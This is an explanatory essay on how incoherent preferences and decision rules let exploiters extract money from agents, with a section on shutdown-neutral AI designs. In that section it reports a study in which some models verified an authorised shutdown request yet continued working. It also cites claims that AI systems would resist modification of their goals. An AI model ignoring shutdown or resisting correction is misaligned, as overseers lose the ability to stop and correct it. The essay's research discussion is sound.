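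Much of the formal case for the other axioms depends on completeness. Gustafsson explains that his arguments for full transitivity and the standard version of independence assume that the agent has no gaps in its preferences, and that his argument for continuity assumes all three of the other axioms. If an agent can safely have gaps, those arguments don't apply to it. His schemes against full circles and the Allais choices still work because they don't need completeness.

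### Is the rule just coherence under another name?

A commenter on Thornley's post thought gaps in an agent's preferences were easy to exploit. When the agent has no preference between two goods, the commenter argued, an exploiter can swap them in whichever direction helps to complete a loop, and the agent has no reason to object. Thornley replied that an agent following his rule will refuse the swap that would complete the loop. The commenter then compared such agents to a rock, which nobody can exploit because it doesn't want anything. Thornley answered that a rock can be described as indifferent between all options, which makes its preferences complete, while his agent's preferences have gaps and the agent can be as powerful as anyone likes.

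Another commenter accepted that the rule might work but thought it was just a more complicated way to be coherent, since an agent could get the same protection without keeping records by ranking everything consistently. The egg example gives this objection some support. Once the agent has traded the egg and the dollar for the album, it will never trade the album for the egg alone, just as if it had always ranked the album above the egg. Thornley accepts that an agent with a single gap would behave almost exactly like one that maximises expected utility, but he says an agent with many gaps may behave quite differently.

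In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) make a stronger claim, that agents with gaps in their preferences do waste things. Wentworth had earlier defended an agent that prefers whichever pizza it already has, anchovy or mushroom, and never trades one for the other, but he now thinks he was wrong. He and Lorell treat an agent with gaps as a committee whose members must all approve any change.

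Suppose one member cares about speed and another about safety. One change would give the first member 10 points and take 1 from the second, and a later change would do the opposite. If each member vetoes the change that would make it lose a point, neither gains anything. A contract to approve both changes would gain each of them 9 points overall. According to Wentworth and Lorell, a system that has made every improvement of this kind will almost certainly have no serious gaps left.

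Petersen replies with a set of proofs in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). His agent compares whole plans instead of single swaps. It rules out any plan that is worse than another available plan, avoids any that was worse than a plan it could have followed earlier, and chooses freely among the rest. In the committee example, approving both changes is better for both members than approving neither, so the agent never ends up with neither. It can work this out without ranking speed against safety.

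Petersen proves that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The result covers agents that work backwards from later choices and agents that stick to a plan, and it extends to cases where chance affects what happens. It requires only that the agent's preferences contain no loop in which at least one step is a strict preference, which is a weaker condition than full transitivity.

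The remaining worry is that the agent's choices will gradually fill in the gaps in its preferences, which Petersen calls trammelling. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it still chose the hay arbitrarily. He also proves that, in cases without chance events, agents that come across options they had never thought of will keep some of their gaps however many choices they make.

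A commenter on Petersen's post objected that this "just frontloads all the trammelling", because the agent settles everything when it picks a plan. Even if the commenter is right, the agent still avoids sure losses. The objection matters mainly to designers who want the gaps in the agent's preferences to last.

### Independence

In the Allais switch example, the agent lost a cent or two by paying to move the switch to B and then paying to move it back. An agent that looks ahead would see that the first payment was pointless, but Gustafsson has a version that exploits this agent too. Suppose the switch is already at B, where the agent wants it, and the exploiter offers to weld it in place for a cent. The agent knows that if the first die shows a 9, it will want the sure million and will move the switch to A. Without the weld, it effectively has gamble 2A. It prefers 2B, so it pays for the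 weld. It would have had 2B without paying if it had left the switch alone.

A similar scheme works on people who dislike unknown odds. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are either black or yellow, in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". In both cases they choose the bet whose odds they know.

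Gustafsson exploits this with a coin toss. The agent has a ticket that pays $100 on heads if the ball is red or yellow, and $100 on tails if it is black. Each colour wins on exactly one side of the coin, so the ticket has a 50% chance of winning whatever is in the urn. After heads, the agent pays a small fee to switch its bet to "black or yellow", and after tails it pays to switch to red. With these switches, each colour still wins on exactly one side of the coin, so the agent has paid the fee without improving its 50% chance of winning. An agent that foresees the switches can also lose money by paying a fee before the toss to keep its original ticket.

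These schemes assume that the agent judges each choice by looking only at the options that remain. An agent that keeps to a plan can avoid them. It decides at the start to leave the switch at B, and leaves it there even if the die shows a 9. Philosophers call this resolute choice. The same policy protects the passenger from the taxi driver's upfront deal, as long as the passenger resolves to refuse all three deals and then turns down the ride to San Francisco.

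To follow the plan, the agent must sometimes act against what it wants at the time. When the die shows a 9, it would rather have a sure $1 million than a 90% chance of $5 million, but it has to take the gamble. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to choose against one's own preferences. He argues that if the agent changes its preferences to match the plan, it has given up the preferences it was trying to defend. The agent could also make it impossible for itself to abandon the plan, but that requires an extra option, which may not be available or may cost more than the exploiter's fee.

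These are good objections to the claim that Allais preferences are rational, but they don't help an exploiter. A developer could write a program that carries out a stored plan without reconsidering it, and the exploiter would get nothing from welding the switch. But a plan covers only the offers the agent expected. If the exploiter waits until the first die has landed to reveal that the switch can move back, the agent has no plan for that and may pay both cents.

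### Continuity

Gustafsson gives the example of someone who prefers two candy bars to one and prefers one to sudden death, but won't accept any risk of death, however small, for the second bar. Bales notes that such an agent will pay a penny to avoid the risk, even as the risk gets smaller and smaller.

Compare this with an agent that maximises expected utility and values its survival at $10 million. To remove a one-in-a-billion risk of death, it would pay up to

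$10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = $0.01

For a one-in-a-trillion risk, it would pay at most a thousandth of a penny. Bales's agent would still pay the whole penny, even if the risk were a trillion times smaller.

The exploiter therefore gets a penny for almost nothing, but the agent does not suffer a sure loss, because it values the slightly lower risk of death it bought more than the penny and couldn't have had the same safety for free. Gustafsson calls this argument almost a money pump, because it also assumes that agents shouldn't pay a fixed price for a vanishingly small change.

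An exploiter can keep collecting pennies from an agent that pays to remove tiny risks only if there are always new risks to remove. The exploiter could create risks and charge to remove them, but that is extortion, which also works on coherent agents. The agent could still spend everything it has on removing tiny risks. Victims of Pascal's mugging face the same danger because they give in to improbable promises of enormous stakes.

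### Agents that don't mind when they shut down

Whether preference gaps are safe matters in practice because some researchers want to build them into AI systems. A system with a goal can usually achieve more of that goal by staying on, which gives it a reason to resist shutdown. Thornley proposes building agents that have no preference between shutting down sooner and shutting down later.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) gives the formal condition, called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. An agent that satisfies POST prefers one course of events to another only if both last equally long. It might prefer five coins to four in a ten-minute run, but it has no preference between a ten-minute run and an hour-long one, whatever happens in either. If these missing preferences led to sure losses, a capable agent would have a reason to fill them in, and might then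 start to resist shutdown.

Suppose the agent is due to shut down at noon with 100 coins. An outsider who controls the schedule offers to move the shutdown to midnight for free, and later offers to move it back to noon for 99 coins. The agent has no preference about either change, so without a safeguard it might agree to both and finish at noon with one coin. With the egg and the album, a difference of a few dollars might leave the agent still without a preference. With shutdown times, a difference of any size does, so two swaps can take nearly everything. Thornley's rule prevents this because the agent has already turned down noon with 100 coins, so it can't accept noon with one.

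But the rule does not stop a simpler trade, in which the agent pays the outsider 99 coins to move the shutdown from noon to one o'clock. The agent doesn't rank one o'clock with one coin below noon with 100, because the two runs differ in length. So the outsider hasn't exploited the agent in the strict sense, but the agent's owner has lost 99 coins. A designer could prevent this by adding a condition to POST that makes the agent compare offers separately for each time at which it might shut down. The agent would then refuse the trade, because having 100 coins is better than having one at every such time.

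*Revisiting the shutdown problem* also describes experiments in which Cullen and colleagues trained agents to satisfy POST in simple grid worlds. The agents collect coins and can make the game longer by stepping on a button. The reward discounts what they earn from games of the same length, which encourages them to vary the length. The researchers score each agent on Neutrality, which is highest when the agent is equally likely to choose each length, and Usefulness, which compares the coins it collects with the most it could have collected in a game of that length.

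They conclude that the method may be a promising way to remove resistance to shutdown. But neither score would reveal the one o'clock problem. An agent with perfect scores would choose a long game worth one coin over a short game worth 100 half the time. The scores also don't measure how an agent would respond to a series of offers from someone trying to exploit it.

Current models do not seem to be neutral about when they stop. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), which Thornley co-wrote, tested seven models on coding benchmarks and real conversations with developers, inserting shutdown requests into tasks that the agents were already working on. The agents had a tool for checking whether a request came from an authorised source. Some confirmed that the request was genuine and still carried on, saying they needed to finish their work.

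The checking tool would matter for Thornley's agents too. An agent that doesn't mind when it shuts down has no reason of its own to resist an outsider who wants to stop it early, so it needs a way to tell the outsider from its owner.

### How the violations compare

| Violation | How an exploiter uses it | How the agent can escape | What the escape costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity: a full circle | Charges for each step round the loop, or charges an agent that looks ahead to be left alone | Looks ahead to avoid the loop, and keeps to a plan of refusing every deal to avoid the upfront charge | It must turn down a swap that it wants at the time |
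| Transitivity: a loop with a tie | Charges for the steps the agent prefers and pays a little to get past the tie | Refuses to return to an earlier position with less money | It must remember past positions, and may stop somewhere it likes less than where it began |
| Completeness | Swaps A for B, then B for A-minus | Never chooses anything it ranks below an option it has turned down | It must remember what it has turned down, and some gaps may close in practice |
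| Independence | Charges for a change and its reversal, or charges to prevent a change the agent knows it will want | Makes a plan before chance events and keeps to it | It must sometimes act against its current preference, and the plan covers only offers it foresaw |
| Continuity | Charges a fixed price to remove ever smaller risks | Suffers no sure loss, but can limit its spending by ignoring risks below some size | It must accept small risks that it would rather pay to avoid |

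## Can a faulty decision rule be exploited when the preferences are consistent?

An agent that ranks every outcome consistently still has to work out which outcome each of its actions would lead to. This is usually easy. For example, carrying an umbrella neither changes the weather nor tells the owner anything new about it. It is harder when somebody has predicted what the agent will do, because the agent's choice is then a clue to things it cannot change. An agent that handles such clues badly can lose money to an exploiter even if its preferences are consistent.

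### Two ways to value an action

The standard example is Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor with an excellent record has already put $1 million in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

An agent that follows evidential decision theory values an action by what it would expect to happen if it learned it had taken that action. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking only the opaque box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) calls it "good news" for the agent to learn that it had left the $1,000 behind.

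An agent that follows causal decision theory values an action by what it would cause. The predictor has already filled the boxes, so if the chance that the million is there is *p*, taking only the opaque box is worth *p* × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000 more. In the expected utility formula, a causal reasoner weights each state by Cr(*s*), its belief in that state, while an evidential reasoner uses Cr(*s* | *a*), its belief in the state given that it does *a*.

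In Newcomb's problem, causal reasoners usually leave with $1,000 and evidential reasoners with $1 million, but the causal reasoner has still gained money, so nobody has exploited it. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) points out that a causal reasoner would expect the opaque box to be empty and so would never pay more than $1,000 to play. To exploit a causal reasoner, an outsider needs a game that the reasoner will enter voluntarily and lose money on.

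### The predictor game

Casper (2020) describes such a game in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, a survey of flaws that he thinks even a superintelligent system might have. The agent can pick box A, pick box B or walk away. The predictor works out beforehand which box the agent will pick. She puts $3 in the other box and −$1 in that one, meaning that the agent will owe her a dollar.

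Let *p* be the agent's degree of belief that the predictor expects it to pick A. A causal reasoner values the boxes as follows:

A: *p* × (−1) + (1 − *p*) × 3 = 3 − 4*p*

B: *p* × 3 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 4*p* − 1

The two values add up to $2 whatever *p* is, so at least one box always looks worth $1 or more. For example, if the agent is 90% sure that the predictor expects A, then B looks worth $2.60. Walking away is worth $0, so the agent plays. If the predictor is always right, the agent loses $1 every round.

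An evidential reasoner judges each box by what it would expect to win if it learned that it had picked that box. If the predictor is right with probability *q*, this is 3 − 4*q* for either box. That is negative when *q* is above 0.75, so the evidential reasoner declines to play.

Memory kept the taxi passenger from completing the loop, but it doesn't help here. Even if a causal reasoner remembers a thousand losses and knows that the predictor has never been wrong, it will still consider one of the boxes worth at least $1.

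Oesterheld and Conitzer's version, Adversarial Offer, works with a less accurate predictor. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The day before, she put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Both believe her predictions are right 75% of the time, so she expects to make $1 − 0.25 × $3 = 25 cents on a sale. But the buyer knows that at least one box is full, so the two boxes' chances of being full must add up to at least 1. One of them must therefore have at least a 50% chance, so buying it appears to gain him at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = 50 cents.

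The seller only needs to predict slightly better than chance, as long as she lowers the prize. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the box instead of $3. The buyer still expects to get at least $1.05 from a box that costs $1, while the seller pays out an average of 0.45 × $2.10 = 94.5 cents per sale and keeps 5.5 cents. People are often this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost.

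A second offer turns the average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The buyer knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday and that this will cost him 25 cents on average, so he pays the 20 cents. He could have kept all his money by refusing both offers. He makes the same kind of mistake as the taxi passenger who paid to stay in Berkeley, even though his preferences, unlike the passenger's, don't run in a circle.

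The seller would make more on average by letting the buyer go ahead on Tuesday, but the Monday fee carries no risk. She can collect it even if she can't predict him correctly, as long as he believes she can. But if she is bluffing, this is fraud rather than exploitation in the narrow sense.

### Defences for a causal reasoner

The buyer could protect itself by tossing a coin to choose a box. If the seller can't predict the toss, the buyer gets a full box at least half the time and makes at least 50 cents a round on average. But Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that a causal reasoner never strictly prefers tossing a coin to taking the box it values more. At best it is indifferent, and if it settles ties in alphabetical order, it is still predictable.

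The seller can also penalise coin-tossing. If she leaves both boxes empty whenever she expects a toss, the buyer may suspect they are empty and keep his dollar, so she earns nothing. But if she can watch him and empty the boxes when he takes out a coin, he knows that tossing it will cost him money. He then chooses without the coin, and the scheme works as before.

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, objects to ruling out randomness. He considers a related betting problem in which, as in the predictor game, each option looks worse as soon as the agent leans towards it. The agent is a person with a button that switches a display between the two options, and the option showing when a hidden timer runs out becomes the choice. If the person reasons causally, they will keep pressing the button, so the result is effectively random. Neal concludes that banning randomisation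 would amount to banning causal reasoning. He adds that a stray thought about dinner or an uncomfortable chair might affect when the person presses the button, so nobody could predict the result without simulating the whole person in detail.

Schwarz reaches a similar conclusion about Adversarial Offer in *More troublesome sequential choices*. In his preferred form of causal decision theory, an agent judges its options by its beliefs at the moment of choice, which change as it makes up its mind, so it never settles on a box. If the predictor can't foresee how this indecision will end, the agent makes a profit on average and has no reason to pay the 20 cents. If she can foresee it, no choice is stable. In that case, Schwarz finds it intuitive that not buying is better than buying, though he can understand the view that rationality neither permits nor forbids any of the options.

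This may be enough to defend causal decision theory as an account of rational choice, but an agent with no stable choice will still do something. If its programming determines what it does, a seller who can run the program can find out what it will do.

Schwarz also discusses a case from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow in which the agent's last decision is stable. The agent picks one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one, with A following C. The predictor has put $0 in the box she expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the box after that and −$100 in the box before it. Suppose the agent has picked A. If it intends to keep A, it should expect B to hold $100, so swapping would gain it $40. If it intends to swap, it should expect A to hold −$100 and B to hold $0, so swapping would lose it $60 instead of $100. It therefore swaps either way and pays $60 for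 an empty box. By symmetry, it would have done the same with B or C. It behaves as if it had circular preferences, although it values only money. It would be safe if its first pick were unpredictable, because the predictor could not then know which box it would end up with.

Another defence is to refuse both boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a buyer who doesn't settle on a single probability for each box. He considers one set of beliefs in which the first box is probably empty and another in which the second is, and he judges each purchase by the set that makes it look worst. Both purchases then look like losses, so he keeps his dollar. In Newcomb's problem he still takes both boxes, because the extra $1,000 is there whichever beliefs he uses. But he will also refuse some good deals. If a seller had put $3 in one of the boxes without trying to predict anyone's choice, this buyer might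 still refuse to pay $1 for either, although choosing by coin toss would give him an even chance of tripling his money.

The buyer could also choose a plan on Monday and follow it on Tuesday. Buying nothing is better than paying 20 cents to buy nothing, so he would refuse the Monday offer. Planning doesn't help if the seller just turns up with the boxes, because the buyer then has no earlier chance to make a plan.

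Finally, a defender of causal decision theory could object that the set-up is irrelevant, which Oesterheld and Conitzer compare to saying that nobody should judge a car by how it performs underwater. They think few decision theorists would accept this objection, since Newcomb's problem, which is meant to show causal decision theory at its best, is just as strange. A seller who can predict causal reasoners also has a financial reason to set up Adversarial Offer, whereas nobody makes money by setting up Newcomb's problem.

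### Predicting an agent by copying it

Predicting a particular choice is much easier if the agent is software. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that if the buyer is a deterministic program and the seller has its source code, she can predict it perfectly. She can run a copy, show it the same offer and see which box it picks, without understanding how it works. In principle, she could do the same with an atom-by-atom copy of a person who chose deterministically, but nobody can make one.

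The copy has to match the original closely, because the two may choose differently if the original remembers something that the copy doesn't or reads a differently worded offer. Many programs generate random numbers by applying a formula to a stored starting value, so a copy with the same starting value will produce the same numbers. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) analyses a version of Adversarial Offer in which the seller predicts the agent by simulating it. The best policy is to pick a box at random if the copy and the original can randomise independently, and to buy nothing if they can't. To protect itself by randomising, a program therefore needs a random number that the exploiter can't copy, such as one drawn from physical noise after she has made her prediction.

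An exploiter without the code might still be able to use the same program many times, as a customer. Suppose she makes the offer 1,000 times and the program picks the first box 700 times. If she then always puts the $3 in the second box, she will predict the program's choice correctly about 70% of the time and make an average of $1 − 0.3 × $3 = 10 cents a round.

An agent that suspects someone is copying it can't be sure it isn't the copy. Neal argues that a causal reasoner should therefore take only the opaque box in a Newcomb problem with near-perfect predictions, because if it is the copy, its choice causes the predictor to put the million there.

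The same thought doesn't help in the predictor game. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the original or the copy, wants the original to win money either way, and thinks the other one will pick A with probability *r*. If it is the original, picking A is worth 3 − 4*r* dollars, as before. If it is the copy, picking A puts −$1 in A and $3 in B, so the original wins 3 − 4*r* dollars on average. Picking A is therefore worth 3 − 4*r* dollars, picking B is worth 4*r* − 1 dollars, and the two values still add up to $2.

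### XOR blackmail

An evidential reasoner avoids the predictor game, but an exploiter can get it to pay for good news. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes an AI system that trades shares. The system has invested in a company and thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal there, which would cost it $150 million. A researcher with a reputation for honesty has the system's source code. She finds out whether there is a scandal and how the system would respond to a letter asking for money. She sends the letter only if there is a scandal or the system will pay her, but not both. The letter explains all of this. Philosophers call a later version of the problem XOR blackmail, after the logical term "exclusive or".

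Suppose the researcher asks for $100 million. The system reasons that if it pays, the letter implies that there is no scandal, so it will lose only $100 million. If it refuses, there must be a scandal, and it will lose $150 million. So it pays. But paying affects only whether the researcher would have written, not whether there is a scandal.

| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Average loss |
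|---|---|---|---|
| A system that would pay | Gets the letter and loses $100 million | Gets no letter and loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
| A system that would refuse | Gets no letter and loses nothing | Gets the letter and loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

Despite its name, this isn't really blackmail, because the researcher tells the truth and neither causes the scandal nor offers to prevent it. A causal reasoner with the same preferences and information would refuse to pay, because paying has no effect on whether the scandal happens.

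Casper notes that a standard defense of evidential decision theory, which works in simpler cases of misleading evidence, fails against XOR blackmail. Suppose that smoking were harmless, but that a genetic lesion caused both cancer and a desire to smoke. An evidential reasoner might avoid smoking because smoking would be evidence that it probably had the lesion. Defenders reply that if the reasoner has already noticed its desire to smoke, it already has that evidence, and smoking adds nothing to it. In XOR blackmail, the letter ties the scandal to the payment itself, so knowing its own inclinations doesn't break the connection for the agent.

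Adopting a policy of refusal in advance does work. Before any letter arrives, even an evidential reasoner can see that it would do better as the kind of system that refuses to pay. It then has to keep to that policy when the letter comes, although paying will look better by then.

The researcher has to predict how the system will respond to her letter, which she can test if she has a copy of the program. She also has to learn about the scandal before the system does and have a reputation for honesty that the system trusts completely, and the copy doesn't help her with either.

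### The Sleeping Beauty bets

In another scheme, the exploiter makes the agent forget its earlier choices. Sleeping Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and researchers toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows all this in advance, but when she wakes, she can't tell which day it is.

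Philosophers disagree about what probability she should give heads when she wakes. "Halfers" say 1/2, because the coin was fair and she was certain to wake at least once. "Thirders" say 1/3, because there are three possible wakings and only one follows heads.

Casper describes a Dutch book against a halfer who reasons causally. On Sunday, a bookmaker offers her a bet that costs her $13 on heads and pays her $16 on tails. It is worth $1.50 on average, so she accepts. Each time she wakes, he offers her a bet that pays $11 on heads and costs $9 on tails. She thinks each result is equally likely, so the bet looks worth 0.5 × $11 − 0.5 × $9 = $1, and she accepts again. If the coin lands tails, she makes this bet twice.

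| | Sunday's bet | Monday's bet | Tuesday's bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | −$13 | +$11 | none | −$2 |
| Tails | +$16 | −$9 | −$9 | −$2 |

She would still lose money even if she foresaw the waking bets. If she knows on Sunday that she will accept them, she expects to lose 0.5 × $18 − 0.5 × $11 = $3.50 on average. Adding Sunday's bet reduces this to a certain loss of $2, so she still takes Sunday's bet.

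The scheme depends on both her belief and her decision rule. A thirder who reasoned causally would value the waking bet at 1/3 × $11 − 2/3 × $9, a loss of about $2.33, and refuse it. A halfer who reasoned evidentially would realise that accepting the bet now means she also accepts it on any other waking, so she would value it at 0.5 × $11 − 0.5 × $18 = −$3.50 and refuse it too. The bookmaker also has to be sure that she will accept any bet with a positive expected value. If she takes Sunday's bet and refuses the others, he loses $1.50 on average.

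Evidential reasoners are vulnerable to a different version, whether they are halfers or thirders. Beauty wakes on both days. On Monday her room is white or black, depending on a coin toss. On Tuesday, depending on a second toss, it is either grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. Before the experiment, she accepts a bet that pays $22 if the second toss gives grey and costs $20 if it gives the opposite colour. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, the bookmaker offers a bet that costs $24 on grey and pays $9 on opposite. Given that her room isn't grey, the chance of opposite is 2/3. If the toss gave opposite, she gets the same offer on both days, and she reasons that accepting now means she will accept both times. The bet therefore looks worth 2/3 × $18 − 1/3 × $24 = $4, so she accepts it. She then loses $2 overall whether the toss gave grey (22 − 24) or opposite (−20 + 9 + 9). A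 causal reasoner counts only one payment of $9, values the bet at −$2 and refuses it.

An exploiter can restore a program to a state saved before the first waking, or run two copies of it at once, whereas no drug makes a person forget exactly one day on demand. An assistant that keeps no record of past conversations may start each one with no memory of the last even if nobody interferes. The exploiter must still control how often the program runs, and the program must believe the description of the experiment. Casper points out that an honest exploiter would have to start and stop the program several times, and that deceiving the program could fail or lead it to unpredictable conclusions.

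### Games with unlimited prizes

An exploiter may not need to predict an agent or erase its memory if the agent sets no limit on how much an outcome can be worth. In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands tails, and the prize starts at $2 and doubles with each heads. The player has a 1/2 chance of winning $2, a 1/4 chance of $4, a 1/8 chance of $8 and so on. Each possibility adds $1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite.

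An agent that values every extra dollar equally would pay any finite price to play. If it paid $1 million, it would have about a 1 in 524,000 chance of winning back more than it paid. Infinite values conflict with the continuity axiom, so this agent isn't fully coherent, but it ranks definite sums of money consistently.

Casper shows how repeating the game produces endless losses. Suppose the agent wins $8. The exploiter offers it another game for the $8 plus an extra $1. The agent agrees because any prize it has won is finite and it values another game infinitely. It will agree again after every game for the same reason.

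The exploiter has to make a credible promise to pay whatever the agent wins, but nobody has unlimited money. If the exploiter can pay at most $2³⁰ (about $1.07 billion), the first 30 possible outcomes each add $1 to the game's expected value, and all the longer runs of heads together add one more dollar, for a total of $31. An agent that knows this limit will pay no more than $31 to play. The promise would be easier to keep if the agent valued something that takes almost no resources to create, such as a high score stored in a computer. The exploiter could double that score by adding one binary digit.

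Casper also describes games in which the agent never collects its winnings, which he calls procrastination paradoxes. In the simplest, the agent has a store of something valuable that doubles at every step and costs a fixed amount to maintain. Once the store is large enough, waiting one more step always looks better than using it now, so the agent keeps paying for the store and never uses it. Discounting later rewards prevents this only if the discount outweighs the store's growth. An agent that discounts by 10% per step will still wait, because each step multiplies the store's discounted value by 2 × 0.9 = 1.8.

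In a version with coin tosses, the agent starts with $2 and can quit at any time. Each heads triples its winnings, while tails on the *k*th toss wipes them out and costs it a further *k* dollars. The first toss is worth 0.5 × $6 − 0.5 × $1 = $2.50, which is more than the $2 it has, and every later toss also looks better than quitting. An agent that always chooses the better-looking option will keep tossing until it gets tails and loses everything.

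An honest operator with limited funds would have to end this game at some point. An operator with $1 billion would have to stop after 18 heads in a row, when the winnings reach about $775 million. If the agent could then keep the money, playing to the end would be worth almost $3,000 on average, and the operator would lose money on average. The trap therefore works only if the game has no end or the agent wrongly believes it has none. Being able to copy the agent does little to help the operator meet either condition.

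### Pascal's mugging

In Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for £100 and promises something enormously valuable in return. The agent thinks the stranger is almost certainly lying, but if the promised reward is large enough, even a tiny chance of getting it seems worth more than £100.

Bales replies that if the agent cares about infinite value, it should compare paying the stranger with other ways of using the £100 to promote infinite value, not just with keeping the money. Paying the stranger probably isn't the best way, especially since the stranger may be lying. Funding research into the same goal, for example, may have a much better chance of success.

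This reply works when the agent has a better use for whatever the stranger wants. It fails if the agent ignores its alternatives, or if the stranger asks for something with no other use, such as opening a door. It can also fail if the stranger is unusually credible, because they have kept a long series of smaller promises or really do control something the agent values. Accepting such a stranger's offer might be the agent's best chance of getting what it prefers.

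With finite rewards, whether the stranger can exploit the agent also depends on how the agent's trust changes as the promised reward grows. Suppose the best alternative use of the £100 is worth 1 unit of value. If the agent gives the stranger a one-in-a-trillion chance of keeping the promise, however large it is, then a promise of two trillion units is worth 2 units in expectation, and the agent pays. If that promise were too small, the stranger could simply name a bigger number. But if the agent's trust falls at least in proportion to the rise in the promised reward, a bigger promise doesn't help the stranger.

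An agent can also protect itself by limiting how much it values any outcome. If no outcome is worth more than a million units to it, the stranger must convince it that the promise has more than a one-in-a-million chance of being kept, however much is promised. But the stranger could test thousands of promises on copies of the agent to find the wording it trusts most, without the original learning that the earlier attempts had failed.

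## Would a highly capable agent still have a flaw that outsiders can predict?

Yudkowsky argues that if an agent is advanced enough, no human will find an incoherence in it that is worth exploiting. An outsider who tests thousands of promises on copies of the agent is looking for a weakness that its designers missed, that training didn't remove, and that the agent hasn't noticed.

### The argument step by step

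His argument on Arbital runs roughly as follows.

1. Incoherence leads to losses that are easy to see, such as $150 in taxi fares, or two cents for moving a switch and moving it back.
2. Designers, training and the agent itself tend to remove losses they can see, provided that this is cheap.
3. If a flaw is simple enough for humans to predict, the agent has enough computing power to find it and remove it in advance.
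4. If a flaw is large enough for humans to care about, it does enough damage to be worth removing.
5. Humans will therefore be unable to predict any large, damaging incoherence in a sufficiently advanced agent.

The second step doesn't require anyone to know decision theory. The taxi passenger only has to notice being back in Berkeley with $150 less, and do something else next time. Programmers who see the fares on the bill will also want to stop them. Training can work even if nobody notices the loss. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that earns more reward, and a program that stays in Berkeley and keeps its money scores higher than one that goes round the loop, so the loop becomes rarer.

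Yudkowsky doesn't expect perfect coherence, because no real agent has enough computing power for it. Suppose, to adapt his example, that an outsider asks an agent how likely a mathematical claim A is to be true, and it answers 40%. The outsider then asks how likely it is that A and another claim, B, are both true. B is a useful step towards proving A, so thinking about B makes the agent more confident, and it answers 70%. But A and B together can't be more likely than A alone. If the outsider bought a $1 bet on A from the agent for 40 cents, and then sold it a $1 bet on "A and B" for 70 cents, the outsider would gain at least 30 cents whether or not the claims were true. To plan this, the outsider would have to know beforehand that B would raise the agent's confidence, which usually means understanding the mathematics better than the agent does. Yudkowsky claims only that humans won't be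 able to predict large mistakes of this kind.

The third step is hard to accept as it stands, because being able to predict a flaw doesn't remove it. A shopkeeper can predict that customers will buy chocolate at the till, and the customers can predict it too, but they still buy it. An agent that learned its habits through training may likewise be able to describe one accurately without being able to change it. The agent also has to think of looking for conflicts among its habits. It may have thousands of habits that could conflict, and an exploiter needs to find only one conflicting pair.

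### What pushes an agent towards coherence

Omohundro (2008) argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that AI systems would repair much of their own incoherence. He expects any system that can improve itself to clarify its goals and express them as a single utility function, unless somebody deliberately counteracts the tendency. In his talk on the paper, he gives the example of a chess program whose owners also want it to play checkers. The program has to choose between the games before it acts, so it needs a way to weigh one against the other. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) makes the stronger claim that self-improvement leads systems to converge on one architecture based on John von Neumann's work in economics.

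One of his critics partly agrees. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* predicts that an AI system with an incoherent design would most likely detect the problem and change itself, becoming more stable and probably safer. But Omohundro predicts on his company's website, Self-Aware Systems (2007), that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification. A system that tried to protect its present preferences, including the conflicts among them, might therefore resist repair and keep its flaws.

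Bales is unsure whether we should expect systems to rewrite themselves. He relies on more ordinary pressures: developers work to make systems competent, people abandon the less capable ones, and AI systems help train other AI systems.

Grace thinks that several pressures favour coherence without guaranteeing it: the agent may want to reform, its makers may want to reform it, or coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. An agent that reforms itself must be able to notice the conflict, care about it and make changes, and nobody knows how strong the pressure to do so is. Grace points out that humans still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years. She doesn't think this settles the matter for AI, because computers have quickly managed things that took biological and cultural evolution that long. Humans may also have benefited from seeming inconsistent, since hypocrisy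 can be useful in a social species. And our ancestors rarely met anyone offering gambles designed to exploit the Allais pattern, so it may have done them almost no harm.

### The exceptions Yudkowsky allows

Yudkowsky grants on Arbital that a method of building agents might be powerful enough to produce an advanced agent and yet certain to overlook some kind of incoherence. Training on ordinary tasks, for example, could leave an agent with a decision rule that loses the predictor games, because the rule does no harm during training if the agent never meets anyone who can predict its choices. But Yudkowsky argues that the flaw will last only if the finished agent also tolerates it, since otherwise the agent will modify itself to remove it. An outsider who wants to exploit the flaw would then have to find it before the agent does.

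Yudkowsky makes another exception for systems that get their power from raw computation. Developers might run a fixed set of algorithms on an enormous amount of hardware while preventing the system from changing itself or building other agents. Such a system could be very capable and still predictably incoherent. He thinks this might be possible but difficult, partly because the system would try to improve itself.

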